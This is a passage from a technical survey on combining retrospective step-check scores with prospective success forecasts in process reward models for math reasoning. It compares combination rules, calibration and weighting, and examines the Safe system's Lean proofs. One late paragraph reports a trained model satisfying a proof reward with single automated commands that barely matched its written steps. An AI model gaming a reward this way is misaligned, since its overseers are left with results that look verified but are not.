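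Verifier-guided self-consistency samples a next step from the generator and accepts it with probability (R × the predictor's output)^α. After five rejections, it makes a weighted choice among the rejected steps. It generates five paths this way and takes a majority vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and α = 10, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 63.1%, compared with 61.8% using the check alone, 62.4% using the forecast alone, and 56.2% for a majority vote over 25 ordinary samples.

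With plain beam search, however, the forecast alone did best. It reached 58.7%, compared with 53.6% for the check multiplied by the forecast and 46.0% for the check alone.

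## What is assumed when the two scores are added, multiplied or weighted?

In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, multiplying a retrospective check by a prospective forecast helped one search procedure but did worse than the forecast alone in another. A *combination rule* such as multiplication turns the two scores into one number, and whether the rule is right depends on which event that number should predict. Let R be the retrospective score, aggregated over all the steps written so far, and let V be the forecast from the same prefix.

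If the combined score is meant to predict a correct final answer, an ideal forecast V would already be the probability of that event given everything in the prefix, including any errors, so a step-check score R would add nothing. Trained forecasts are not ideal. If a verifier overlooks a sign error that a step checker catches, the low R is evidence that V is too high. Combining the scores can then correct the forecast, and how much weight R should get depends on how faulty the forecast is.

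The event could also be a correct answer reached by valid steps. R then matters even if V is a perfect forecast, because two errors that cancel in the shirt problem give V = 1 on an invalid path. Once a path is finished, this event is the same as validity, because the answer must be right if every step follows from the problem and the last one answers the question. An ideal R would then be the only score needed, and a calibrated V could not be lower than a calibrated R. For this event, V adds information beyond R mainly while the path is unfinished.

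### What one score can make up for

Suppose a search program must choose among three unfinished solutions to one problem. A has sound steps but poor prospects (R = 0.95, V = 0.40). B is middling on both (R = 0.60, V = 0.70). C probably contains an error but will very likely end in the right answer (R = 0.30, V = 0.97).

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum, R + V | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.27 | A |
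| Product, R × V | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.29 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.97 | C |
| R × V³ | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.27 | C |
| Multiplied odds | 0.927 | 0.778 | 0.933 | C |

(The last row converts each score p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the two odds, and converts the result back to a probability.)

A weighted sum, R + βV, assumes that a gain in one score makes up for a loss in the other at a fixed rate. With β = 1, a loss of 0.10 in R lowers the total as much as a loss of 0.10 in V, whether R falls from 0.95 to 0.85 or from 0.10 to zero. A strong check can therefore make up for a forecast of almost certain failure. Changing β changes the rate, but B never has the highest total. A has it if β is below about 1.14, and C has it if β is above that. On a graph of the three pairs, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, and no weighted sum with positive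 weights can select such a point. Weighted sums can therefore favour lopsided candidates over balanced ones, whatever the value of β.

In a product, proportional changes matter, so halving one score cancels out doubling the other. If B's R falls from 0.60 to 0.50, V has to rise from 0.70 to 0.80 to keep the sum the same, but to 0.84 to keep the product the same. With R at 0.05, even a perfect forecast leaves the product at 0.05. Liu and colleagues chose a weighted product for *Safe* over a weighted sum, a minimum and a maximum so that a score near 0 from either source would make the total low.

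The weights in a product have to be exponents. Multiplying V by 3 would triple every candidate's product and leave the order unchanged, whereas cubing V makes differences in V count three times as much on a logarithmic scale. If R keeps an exponent of 1, A wins when V's exponent is below about 0.82, B wins when it is between about 0.82 and 2.12, and C wins when it is higher.

A product also gives each verifier a veto, so one false alarm with R = 0 eliminates a good candidate. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which designs a reward for training reasoning models, limits this power through *bounded multiplication*. It multiplies a score for useful steps by factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with a certain fault and λ is below 1, so no factor can reach zero. It avoids a sum because brevity could then make up for poor quality. Applied to the three candidates, the same idea gives

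> (1 − λ(1 − R)) × V

With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.39, B 0.56 and C 0.63, so C ranks first. This weight makes an invalid path half as valuable as a valid one, which is reasonable for some users and bad for others.

Taking the minimum allows no compensation, because raising the higher score doesn't change the result. Taking the maximum allows complete compensation, so C wins on its forecast and would still win if its R were 0. Both rules compare R directly with V, which makes sense only if a 0.6 from the checker means the same as a 0.6 from the forecaster.

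Logistic regression learns its weights from examples, but the form of its inputs determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. If the inputs are the raw scores, it gives the same ranking as a weighted sum. If they are the logarithms of the scores, it gives the same ranking as a weighted product. If they are log-odds, weights of 1 give the last row of the table, where C's forecast of 0.97 has odds of 32 to 1 and outweighs a check with odds of 7 to 3 against.

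*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from work on making responses both helpful and harmless. One response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each property. Another has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. Their log-odds have the same sum, but if the two properties are independent, the first response has a 0.81 chance of being good on both and the second has a 0.45 chance. The paper therefore adds log-probabilities instead of log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities.

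Multiplying doesn't always give better results than adding. *MatrixReward* (2026), a paper on open-ended writing, combines two sets of weights for grading criteria. The average score over four benchmarks was 59.98 when the weights were multiplied, 61.47 to 62.04 when they were added in fixed proportions, and 63.02 when the mixture varied by group. The paper suggests that multiplication can amplify or shrink some weights too much. These were weights on criteria, not probabilities that a path is valid or will succeed, so the result is only a reason not to assume that multiplying works better.

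### The probability argument for multiplying

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, multiply R by V. They call the two scores orthogonal and justify the product by the chain rule of probability, which in this case is

> P(valid and successful) = P(valid) × P(successful | valid)

R estimates the first factor, but V doesn't estimate the second. It estimates P(successful), the chance of a correct answer whether or not the steps so far are valid. Suppose a prefix is valid with probability 0.7, and the completer reaches the right answer with probability 0.8 if it is valid and 0.2 if it is not. Then

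> V = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
>
> P(valid and successful) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
>
> R × V = 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.43

Multiplying the two scores is right only if the validity of the steps makes no difference to success, which is a strange assumption for anyone who checks steps hoping to get better answers.

The underestimate can change a ranking because it does not lower every candidate by the same proportion. For example, a second prefix might be valid with probability 0.9 and succeed with probability 0.6 whether or not it is valid, perhaps because the doubtful step is irrelevant to the rest. Its joint probability and its product are both 0.54. The first prefix has a slightly higher joint probability (0.56 against 0.54) but a much lower product (0.43 against 0.54).

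The product would be exact if the check were certain, because the joint probability is V when R = 1 and 0 when R = 0. The error arises because both verifiers are unsure about the same step. In the example, the forecast is 0.62 instead of 0.8 because it already accounts for the 30% chance of an error, and multiplying by 0.7 deducts for that chance again. Multiplication is therefore easier to defend for a checker that is nearly always right and nearly always sure than for one that scores many steps around 0.7.

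No formula can recover the joint probability from R and V alone. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues make this point about properties in general: separate scores give the probability of each property, but the probability of having both depends on how they interact. The two scores do set limits. The joint probability can't exceed the smaller score, and it can't be lower than R + V − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the three candidates, the limits are:

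| Candidate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.30 |

If the scores are accurate, A has a higher joint probability than C however the two events depend on each other, so the rules that select C can't be ranking candidates by that probability. The scores don't determine whether A is better than B. The equal sum ranks these candidates by their lowest possible joint probability and the minimum ranks them by their highest, so the two rules rank A and B differently. The product lies between these limits and equals the joint probability when the events are independent.

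Wang, Nagpal and colleagues explicitly assume independence for their rule, meaning that once the prompt and response are fixed, a judgement on one property does not depend on the judgements on the others. This assumption seems more plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness than for validity and success, since a completer usually does better from a valid prefix.

One repair is to train the forecaster only on prefixes that people or a reliable judge have accepted, so that it estimates P(successful | valid), the factor in the chain rule. In the example above it would output 0.8, and multiplying by 0.7 would give the correct 0.56. The product still does not account for errors in steps that the completer has yet to write. If those steps must also be valid, a training example should count as a success only if a checker accepts the whole continuation.

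*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to multiply step scores of a single kind. Its model estimates h(t), the probability that a path enters a wrong state at step t, given that it has not entered one before. A wrong state is one from which the path can no longer yield the correct answer. The product of the factors 1 − h(t), written S, is therefore the probability that the path never enters a wrong state. Since ln S is the sum of the terms ln(1 − h(t)), each term can serve as the training reward for its step. S has the same meaning for every path, so users can compare it across paths and questions. When S was used to choose among 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, it reached 56.6%, against 54.6% for a conventional PRM trained on the same data.

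Their derivation predicts only the answer. It equates having no wrong state with reaching a correct answer, so it counts a path with two errors that cancel out as having no errors. Partway through a path, S also doesn't forecast the final answer. If every step of a four-step solution has h = 0.1, S after the first step is 0.9, although only 66% of such solutions end in the right answer. Multiplying S by V would therefore still combine scores for two different events.

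### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of the candidate solutions have correct answers, and two verifiers each give a solution a 0.8 probability of having a correct answer. If the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, each score multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. If the second verifier only repeats the first, its score adds no information and the probability is still 0.8. In both cases the product of the scores is 0.64, which is the probability that two independent events, each with probability 0.8, both occur.

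The general rule for independent verdicts about the same event is

> combined odds = odds from verdict 1 × odds from verdict 2 / prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before either verdict. Suppose a generator solves an easy question 80% of the time, which gives prior odds of 4. If both verdicts are also 0.8, the combined odds are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, or a probability of 0.8, because neither verdict adds information about this particular solution beyond what was known about the question. This case is realistic, since He and colleagues showed that a predictor can look accurate across questions by recognising which ones are easy. Leaving out the prior doesn't change the ranking of solutions to a single question, because they all share the same prior, but it makes the combined probability too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones.

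Most pairs of verifiers are partly dependent. In *DuaShepherd*, the two scores come from two output layers on one shared language model, and the two models that produced its training labels both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If that model tends to misread "$14.40 after 60% off", both scores could be high because of the same misreading. The scores are called orthogonal because of what they are meant to measure, but their errors may still be dependent.

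A researcher can test for overlap by comparing R and V on labelled solutions, separately for those with wrong answers and those with right answers. If a high R usually comes with a high V among the wrong answers, the verifiers share blind spots. Correlation over all solutions is not a useful test, because two good verifiers will often agree because both are right.

### The analogy with A*

Chen and colleagues base their weighted sum on A*, a search algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. A* finds a cheap route through a network by ranking each point n on

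> f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h is the estimated cost from n to the goal. A driver who has covered 30 kilometres and expects another 20 can add them, because the lengths of successive stretches add up. Chen and colleagues replace g with the score for past steps and h with the forecast, which they weight by β.

But these scores are probabilities, and probabilities of successive events multiply. To get costs that add, we have to take their negative logarithms. For B, the costs are −ln 0.60 = 0.51 and −ln 0.70 = 0.36, which add to 0.87. Converting back gives e^(−0.87) = 0.42, the product of the two scores. So the analogy with A* supports multiplying the scores, and a weight on h becomes an exponent on V.

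The scores overlap even on a log scale. In A*, g measures the distance already travelled and h estimates the distance remaining, but V depends on the whole prefix. An error in the second step therefore lowers R directly and V indirectly. The forecast corresponding to h would again be the chance of success given that the steps so far are valid.

Chen and colleagues allow g to be the product, minimum, maximum or mean of the past step scores. If g is the product, the sum also has the length effect described in the previous section, though this matters only when the candidates have different numbers of steps.

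A* is also guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route if h never overestimates the remaining cost, which for probabilities means that the forecast must never be too low. Trained forecasts can't ensure that, and giving h extra weight can break the guarantee even in A* itself. Chen and colleagues present A* as an inspiration, and their sum can still work well, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments because the theory of A* doesn't apply.

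Their settings for β show how little the theory constrains the weight. They list nine values between 1.0 and 3.5, one for each combination of three models and three datasets, without explaining how they chose them. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, β was 1.0 on the easy GSM8K problems and 2.5 on MATH-500. For the Llama model, it was 2.5 on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH-500. With the three candidates above, β = 1.0 selects A, while all of their other values select C.

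### Putting both scores on one scale

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a program ranks solutions by one score, any transformation that preserves their order leaves best-of-N and beam search unchanged, so the score doesn't need to be *calibrated*, meaning that solutions with a score of 0.7 need not succeed 70% of the time. This no longer holds when two scores are combined, because changing the scale of one can reverse the ranking even though the order within each score stays the same.

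Training labels alone can cause such a change. A verifier that perfectly fits Math-Shepherd's hard labels outputs 1 − (1 − V)^8 instead of V. With V at 0.40, 0.70 and 0.97, its outputs for A, B and C are 0.983, 0.9999 and practically 1. The forecasts keep their order but are now almost equal, so R determines the ranking, and A scores highest under the sum, the product and the minimum. DuaShepherd's forecast labels come from a model trained on Math-Shepherd's data. A real model won't fit the labels perfectly, but its product may depend less on the forecast than R × V would.

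When Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with measured success rates, the scores were often too high, especially for weaker generators and for harder problems unlike the training data. To correct this, the researchers compute soft Monte Carlo labels with the generator in use and train a new output layer on those labels.

This layer predicts *quantiles*, values that the true success rate should fall below with a given frequency. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Park and colleagues want this cautious estimate for deciding how many solutions to sample. The median is a more natural choice for combining with a check, because the 10% quantile depends on both how likely success is and how unsure the verifier is.

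They found that *temperature scaling*, which divides all log-odds by the same constant, was inadequate for this task. One limitation is that it can move scores towards or away from 0.5 but not across it, so no temperature can correct a score of 0.6 to match a success rate of 0.3.

The retrospective score, R, also needs calibration. It should match how often people or a reliable judge find the steps valid, whereas the prospective score should match how often rollouts reach the right answer. Calibrating both against final answers would make R a second forecast of whether the answer will be right.

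*Expected calibration error*, a common measure of calibration, groups predictions of similar size and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that came true. Park and colleagues warn that a verifier can get a perfect result on this measure by giving every input the dataset's average success rate. Calibration also doesn't prevent double counting, because the two verdicts of 0.8 can both be perfectly calibrated even if the second is a copy of the first.

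### Choosing the weights

Calibrated scores can still deserve different weights. In one DuaShepherd test, the forecast was much weaker than the check, and the equal product got 62.2% of answers right, slightly fewer than the check alone (62.6%). An equal product can't reduce the influence of a poor verifier, but a fitted rule can. A simple one is

> ln odds(event) = b₀ + b₁ × ln odds(R) + b₂ × ln odds(V)

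The researcher collects solutions that neither verifier saw in training, labels whether the event occurred in each one, and fits the three numbers by logistic regression. If the verifiers provide the same information, b₁ and b₂ add up to about 1, and two scores of 0.8 combine to 0.8. If the verifiers are independent and the prior probability of the event is 0.5, both weights approach 1, and the same two scores combine to 0.94. Weights below these values correct for overconfident scores.

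The labels used to fit the combination determine what it predicts. Labels for final answers are enough if the combination only has to predict whether the answer is correct. If it must also predict whether the steps are valid, someone has to judge the steps, because a rule fitted to answers alone will weight R only by how much it helps predict correct answers.

That weight can be small even for a rigorous-sounding check. In the Lean 4 pipeline of Liu and colleagues, 56.7% of steps with a successful proof belonged to solutions with a correct answer, compared with 40.4% of steps whose proof attempt failed. The odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of only 1.9, whereas moving from a calibrated forecast of 0.5 to one of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4. A single proved step is weak evidence about the answer, partly because later steps can still go wrong and partly because translation and proof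 search are unreliable.

When the goal is to select among solutions to the same question, a regression on data pooled from many questions may give V a high weight merely because V tends to be higher on easy questions. Fitting on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same question avoids this, and b₀ cancels out. The final accuracy must be measured on questions that were not used to fit the weights, because otherwise a researcher who tries many values of β will find one that happens to suit the test set.

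The best weights may also change along a path. Chen and colleagues tested error detection on PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models, and found that a retrospective PRM did better on early steps and a forecasting model did better on later ones. This is plausible because an early forecast has to cover many unwritten steps, while a late one can be based on most of the solution. Their combined model still uses the same β at every position. A simple alternative would be to fit separate weights for early, middle and late steps, if there is enough labelled data for each.

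*P2S* (2026) uses a single kind of score and weights it by step position. Its training reward is a weighted average of step rewards in which later steps count more, to give the model a "grace period" for exploring the problem and correcting early mistakes. This weighting suits a reward meant to tolerate false starts, but it would be wrong for a check that requires every step to be valid, because an uncorrected error in the second step is as serious as one in the tenth.

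Weights can depend on how reliable a score is for a particular prefix. The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is surer of μ. The standard deviation of its estimate is

> σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A forecast of 0.7 has σ = 0.20 if κ is 4, but only 0.05 if κ is 99. The program selects a solution by averaging μ over the steps and subtracting a penalty proportional to the share of steps with σ above a threshold. In best-of-16 selection on mathematics problems with images, accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard PRM, averaged over four benchmarks. The models also differ in how they learned from rollout counts, so this gain can't all be due to the penalty.

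Penalising uncertainty is justified because best-of-N selects the highest of many estimates, and an uncertain estimate is more likely to be the highest by accident. This holds even though a calibrated 0.7 means a 70% chance of success whatever its σ. When combining R with V, the more direct response is to lower b₂ wherever σ is large, so that an uncertain forecast has less influence in either direction.

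*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) weights several forecasters separately for each prefix. A small network learns from held-out rollout counts which forecasters are reliable on which prefixes. A second adjustment then shifts weight towards the forecasters with lower scores, to counter the overestimation that Park and colleagues reported. This helps when forecasts are too high, but they may be too low if the generator is stronger than the model that wrote the training rollouts, and the adjustment would then make them worse.

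They split the error of a forecast into two parts, which shows why the weights need refitting when the generator changes:

> score − V for the new generator = (score − V for the old completer) + (V for the old completer − V for the new generator)

The first part is the verifier's own error, and the second would remain even if the verifier were perfect. In the shirt problem, a strong completer succeeded from step 1 in 98% of rollouts and a weaker one in 55%. If a verifier trained on the strong completer gives this step 0.95, its score is 0.03 too low for that completer and 0.40 too high for the weaker one. When Qiao and colleagues compared a trained PRM's scores with the success rates of a weaker 2-billion-parameter model, the scores were too high on average on both datasets, and more so on the one unlike the training data.

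Changing the generator doesn't change the correct value of R, but the checker may estimate it less accurately if the new generator writes in an unfamiliar style or makes subtler mistakes. Both calibrations therefore need checking on fresh solutions, though only the forecast needs new rollouts. After that, b₁ and b₂ should be refitted.

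## What happened when formal step checks were combined with a learned forecast?

Liu and colleagues introduced the terms "prospective" and "retrospective" to describe *Safe*, a system that multiplies a score from machine-checked proofs by a score from a Math-Shepherd PRM. *Safe* chose correct answers more often than the PRM alone for all four language models they tested, though mostly by less than two percentage points. They attribute the gain partly to combining retrospective and prospective scores, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from several others.

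### How *Safe* scores a solution

A language model first splits a finished solution into steps, following examples from PRM800K. GPT-4o then receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step under test. It either writes a theorem in Lean 4 that should hold if the step is correct, or replies that the step needs no check. Its instructions require a theorem for every numerical operation, however simple. GPT-4o has up to three attempts to write a theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed.

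The shirt problem is one of their examples. The theorem for its last step has the same two assumptions and the same conclusion as the logic-solver version given earlier.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each attempt. Each step ends in one of four states: proved, proof failed, formalisation failed, or no verification required.

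A small recurrent network, an LSTM, turns these states into the retrospective score R. It has two layers with a hidden size of 64, and its only input is one of four symbols per step, without the solution or the theorems. Liu and colleagues trained it on solutions to training problems, each labeled by whether its final answer was correct. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were enough.

For the forecast V, they average the PRM's step scores. The published formula for the combined score is

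> score = R^α × V^(1 − α)

The combined score depends only on the forecast when α = 0 and only on the formal score when α = 1. When α = 0.5, it gives the same ranking as the product R × V. Liu and colleagues call α a hyper-parameter but don't report its value or how they chose it.

### What one formal verdict is worth

Liu and colleagues ran the checker on solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 MATH training problems. They released the 30,809 resulting theorems as *FormalStep*, a benchmark for theorem provers. They also counted how often steps in each state belonged to a solution with a correct final answer:

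| State | Steps | Share of all steps | On a path with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Proof failed | 5,792 | 13.3% | 40.4% |
| No verification required | 10,049 | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Formalisation failed | 2,794 | 6.4% | 48.9% |
| All | 43,652 | 100% | 51.0% |

As the previous section noted, the odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of only 1.9 between proved and failed steps. For a twenty-step solution, the underlying counts imply about two failed proofs if the final answer is right and about three if it is wrong. Many right and wrong solutions will therefore give the LSTM similar inputs.

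Errors elsewhere on the path explain some of this weakness, but the pipeline also loses information at each stage.

The paper reports that 72.2% of steps have a well-formed theorem, although its own counts give 70.6%. Most of the other steps have no theorem because GPT-4o classified them as not needing a check. The prover proved 81.2% of the theorems. More attempts would hardly have helped, since the proof rate in a separate test rose from 63% after one attempt to 80% after eight and 82% after 16, but only to 82.5% after 32.

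A proof is also relevant to a step only if the theorem matches that step. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated 80.9% of the theorems a good match for their steps. It gave lower ratings to 5,871 theorems, and a similar number, 5,792, went unproved. If these were largely the same theorems, most failed proofs would reflect bad translations rather than bad steps. If they were different theorems, thousands of proofs would be about something other than the step. Depending on the overlap, between 44% and 57% of all steps had a proof of a theorem that the judge considered a good match.

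Even the printed examples contain translation errors. In one of the examples that GPT-4o is meant to imitate, the step sets x = 2 in ax + 3 = x − 5 and correctly gets a = −3. The theorem sets x = 3 instead, which would make a equal to −5/3, so the theorem is false and cannot be proved. Another example concerns the six-digit number 21420N, whose last digit is N. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is about 21420 + N instead of 214200 + N.

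Oddly, the table also shows that steps GPT-4o exempted from checking were almost as bad a sign for the answer as failed proofs. This may be because wrong solutions contain more restating and filler. The LSTM can learn from this pattern and from the number of steps, so its score may partly reflect how a solution is written rather than whether its steps are valid. Hiding the proof results from the LSTM while leaving the rest of the sequence intact would show how much the proofs contribute.

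### Choosing among five solutions

The main test was best-of-5 selection. As a control, Liu and colleagues also combined PRMs with ordinary outcome reward models. The best of these pairs joined the Math-Shepherd PRM to ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model. These are the accuracies on MATH-500, in percent:

| Generator | PRM alone | Formal score alone | PRM and ArmoRM | *Safe* | At least one of five correct |
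|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.7 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 49.7 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

The formal score works surprisingly well even though it reduces each step to one of four symbols. It matched a majority vote for GPT-4o and beat it by 4.6 to 8.9 points for the other three generators. Adding it to the PRM improved results by 0.6 to 2.7 points, or 1.7 on average.

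*Safe* also beat the PRM on the two other datasets, by 0.2 to 1.0 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 to 3.0 on CollegeMath. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains on GSM8K were small because the generators made so few mistakes that the LSTM had little to learn from. ArmoRM was the only verifier to beat *Safe* anywhere, scoring 74.7% against 74.2% on GPT-4o's CollegeMath solutions.

They compared four combination rules on Llama 3.1's MATH-500 solutions:

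| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Formal score alone | 55.1 |
| PRM alone | 55.2 |
| Minimum | 57.0 |
| Maximum | 58.2 |
| Weighted sum | 59.6 |
| Weighted product (*Safe*) | 60.0 |

The product scored 0.4 points higher than the weighted sum, a difference of two problems out of 500, which is too small to justify preferring either rule.

The PRM's 55.2% in this comparison also conflicts with the 58.1% in the main results. Measured against 55.2%, all four rules improve on the PRM, and the product gains 4.8 points. Measured against 58.1%, the minimum does worse, the maximum does about as well, and the product gains 1.9 points. The 58.1% figure is the safer baseline because it also appears in the control experiment and gives the smaller gain.

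### How large the gain is compared with chance

Another set of 500 equally hard problems would give somewhat different scores. The standard error of an accuracy p is

> √(p(1 − p) / 500)

With 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy score is 2.2 points at 58% and 1.8 points at 80%. If two verifiers were tested on separate sets of 500 problems, the standard error of their difference would be about 3 points near 58%, and none of the gains on MATH-500 would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

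The comparison with the PRM is tighter than that if both verifiers choose among the same five solutions, because only the problems that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose *Safe* alone is right on 25 problems and the PRM alone on 15. The gain is 10 problems, or 2 points, and its standard error is

> √(25 + 15 − 10²/500) / 500 = 1.3 points

If the two disagreed on only 20 problems, split 15 to 5, the gain would still be 2 points, but its standard error would be 0.9. A 2-point gain can therefore be anywhere from suggestive to fairly convincing, depending on how many problems the two disagree on, which can't be worked out from the accuracies alone.

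Some published scores, such as 58.1%, are impossible in a single run on 500 problems, so they are probably averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the random variation from sampling solutions but not from the choice of problems.

*Safe* scores higher than the PRM in all twelve comparisons, which is better evidence than any single comparison, although four generators solving the same problems are not four independent tests. The evidence would be much weaker if Liu and colleagues had tuned α on the test problems. Setting α = 0 reproduces the PRM's ranking, so the best α for a given test set can never score below the PRM.

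The advantage over the ordinary pair is harder to distinguish from chance. It is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points for three of the generators, or two to four problems each. Only the 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math look substantial. The ordinary pairs may also have been tuned less. Two of them scored slightly below their better member, which couldn't happen if someone had chosen the best weight for each pair on the test problems.

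### Does looking both ways explain it?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores work well together because one is prospective and informal, while the other is retrospective and formal. The experiment changes timing and formality together, so it can't show which one matters.

The explanation based on time is the weaker one here because best-of-5 compares finished solutions. The PRM's last score and the LSTM's output both estimate whether the answer already written is correct, although averaging also includes the PRM's forecasts from earlier in the solution, when some steps were still unwritten. The two scores differ much more in the evidence they use than in what they predict.

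Adding a second score to the PRM helped even in the control, which used ArmoRM instead of formal proofs. On Llama 3.1's solutions, ArmoRM alone and the formal score alone both reached 55.1%. Adding ArmoRM to the PRM gained 1.5 points, and adding the formal score gained 1.9. Over the four generators, the average gain was 0.7 points with ArmoRM and 1.7 with the formal score, so ordinary ensembling could account for about two fifths of the improvement from adding the formal score.

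The rest may come from the errors being more independent. The PRM and ArmoRM both score the text directly and can overrate the same plausible but wrong sentence, whereas a proof attempt tends to fail for different reasons. This would support combining different kinds of evidence, whether or not one of them is a forecast.

Two other differences could contribute. GPT-4o, which is stronger than three of the four generators, decides which steps need checking and how to state them. The LSTM also learned from the generators' solutions to problems from the same datasets, while the PRM was used ready-made. Refitting the PRM's output on those 2,000 solutions would make the comparison fairer. Replacing only the Lean verdicts with a language model's verdicts on the same steps would isolate the role of formal proof.

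### Cost, and the alternative of drawing more solutions

In the FormalStep run, each step took on average 1.02 attempts at a theorem and 6.97 attempts at a proof. Lowering the limit from 16 proof attempts to 8 reduces the average number of proof attempts to 2.67, and the prover still proves over 80% of the theorems. From these numbers, Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes 4 to 8 times as many model queries as scoring it with a PRM.

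Counting queries probably understates the difference. A prover has to write out a proof on every attempt, while a PRM only outputs a number and can score all the steps of a finished solution in one pass.

The computation *Safe* uses for verification could instead go towards generating more solutions, with a verifier that needs less computation choosing among them. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting the PRM or ArmoRM choose from up to about 60 solutions, while *Safe* still chose from five. They conclude that verification is the better use of computation for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but that generating more solutions may still be better for Llama 3. This may be because only 48.9% of problems in the main results had a right answer among Llama 3's five solutions, so even a perfect verifier would fail on more than half. Liu and colleagues also concede that in some cases the gain may not be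 significant when verification takes similar amounts of computation.

### Later work with Lean

Three studies from 2026 use Lean to judge informal reasoning or to train reasoning models. None of them repeats the experiment of adding formal step verdicts to a PRM, but they provide independent evidence about how noisy such verdicts are.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean only to produce training labels. A language model writes each proof step in prose, with a matching Lean step, without access to Lean's output. Lean then finds the first step that fails, and a second model classifies the error as one in the mathematics or only in the formal version.

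Claude Opus 5 then reviewed samples of the labelled proofs and steps without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that had passed, but it found no error in 20 of 47 that had failed. Where the second model had attributed the failure to the formal version, the reviewer judged the step sound in 77% to 93% of cases. Even in the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The reviewer is also fallible, but its verdicts suggest that a failed Lean check is much weaker evidence of an error than a successful check is of correctness, at least when the same model writes the prose and the formal step together.

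Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore discarded every proof whose first failure was on the formal side, which removed more than a third of the incorrect proofs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on the remaining prose and labels. The trained verifier doesn't use Lean, so formal checking is needed only to prepare the data. When it chose among 16 proofs for each of 30 olympiad problems, 35.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 32.4% for random selection and 33.2% for a verifier trained in the same way on PRM800K. These were proof problems, so there was no answer forecast to combine with the check.

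Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, formalise whole answers instead of steps. A solver lists eight candidate answers in order of confidence, and each one becomes a theorem stating that it is the answer to the problem. The program returns the highest-ranked candidate whose theorem passes Lean's type check. The check only establishes that a theorem is well-formed, so a theorem stating that the shirt cost $23.04 could pass as easily as one stating that it cost $36.

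Feng and Shi had considered requiring a proof of each answer. With one attempt per candidate on MATH-500, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved only 31.4% of the right answers from Gemini 3 Pro. It also proved about 7% of wrong answers on average across their datasets and solvers, because some faulty translations turn a wrong answer into a provable theorem. These rates imply that a proof of a whole answer multiplies the odds that it is right by roughly four, more than a proof of a single step does in *Safe*. But most right answers are never proved, so they rely on the solver's ranking as well as the formal signal.

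Their results also show that translation noise can lower selection accuracy. When a model translated each of Gemini's candidates separately, the theorem for the right answer passed the type check in 87.3% of cases, and selection accuracy on MATH-500 was 70.2%. When they translated one candidate and edited only the answer for the others, the pass rate rose to 98.7% and selection accuracy to 79.4%.

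Liu and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as a next step for formal checking. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a failed attempt at one version of this. The model being trained had to write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning on logic problems. It earned the reward for a verified proof only 13.77% of the time on one set of problems and 4.35% on another. The proofs that compiled were often a single automated command that barely resembled the written steps. The model's answers were also less accurate, and its reasoning less sound, than those of a model rewarded only for its final answers.

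## What happens when one model learns both kinds of score?

*Safe* computes its two scores with separate systems and multiplies them at the end. DuaShepherd and BiRM, both from 2025, each train one language model to output both scores. After processing the problem and the steps so far, the model has a *hidden state* h, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the text. A small output layer, or *head*, turns this list into a score. In DuaShepherd, each head takes a weighted sum of the numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

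> R = σ(w₁ · h + b₁)
>
> V = σ(w₂ · h + b₂)

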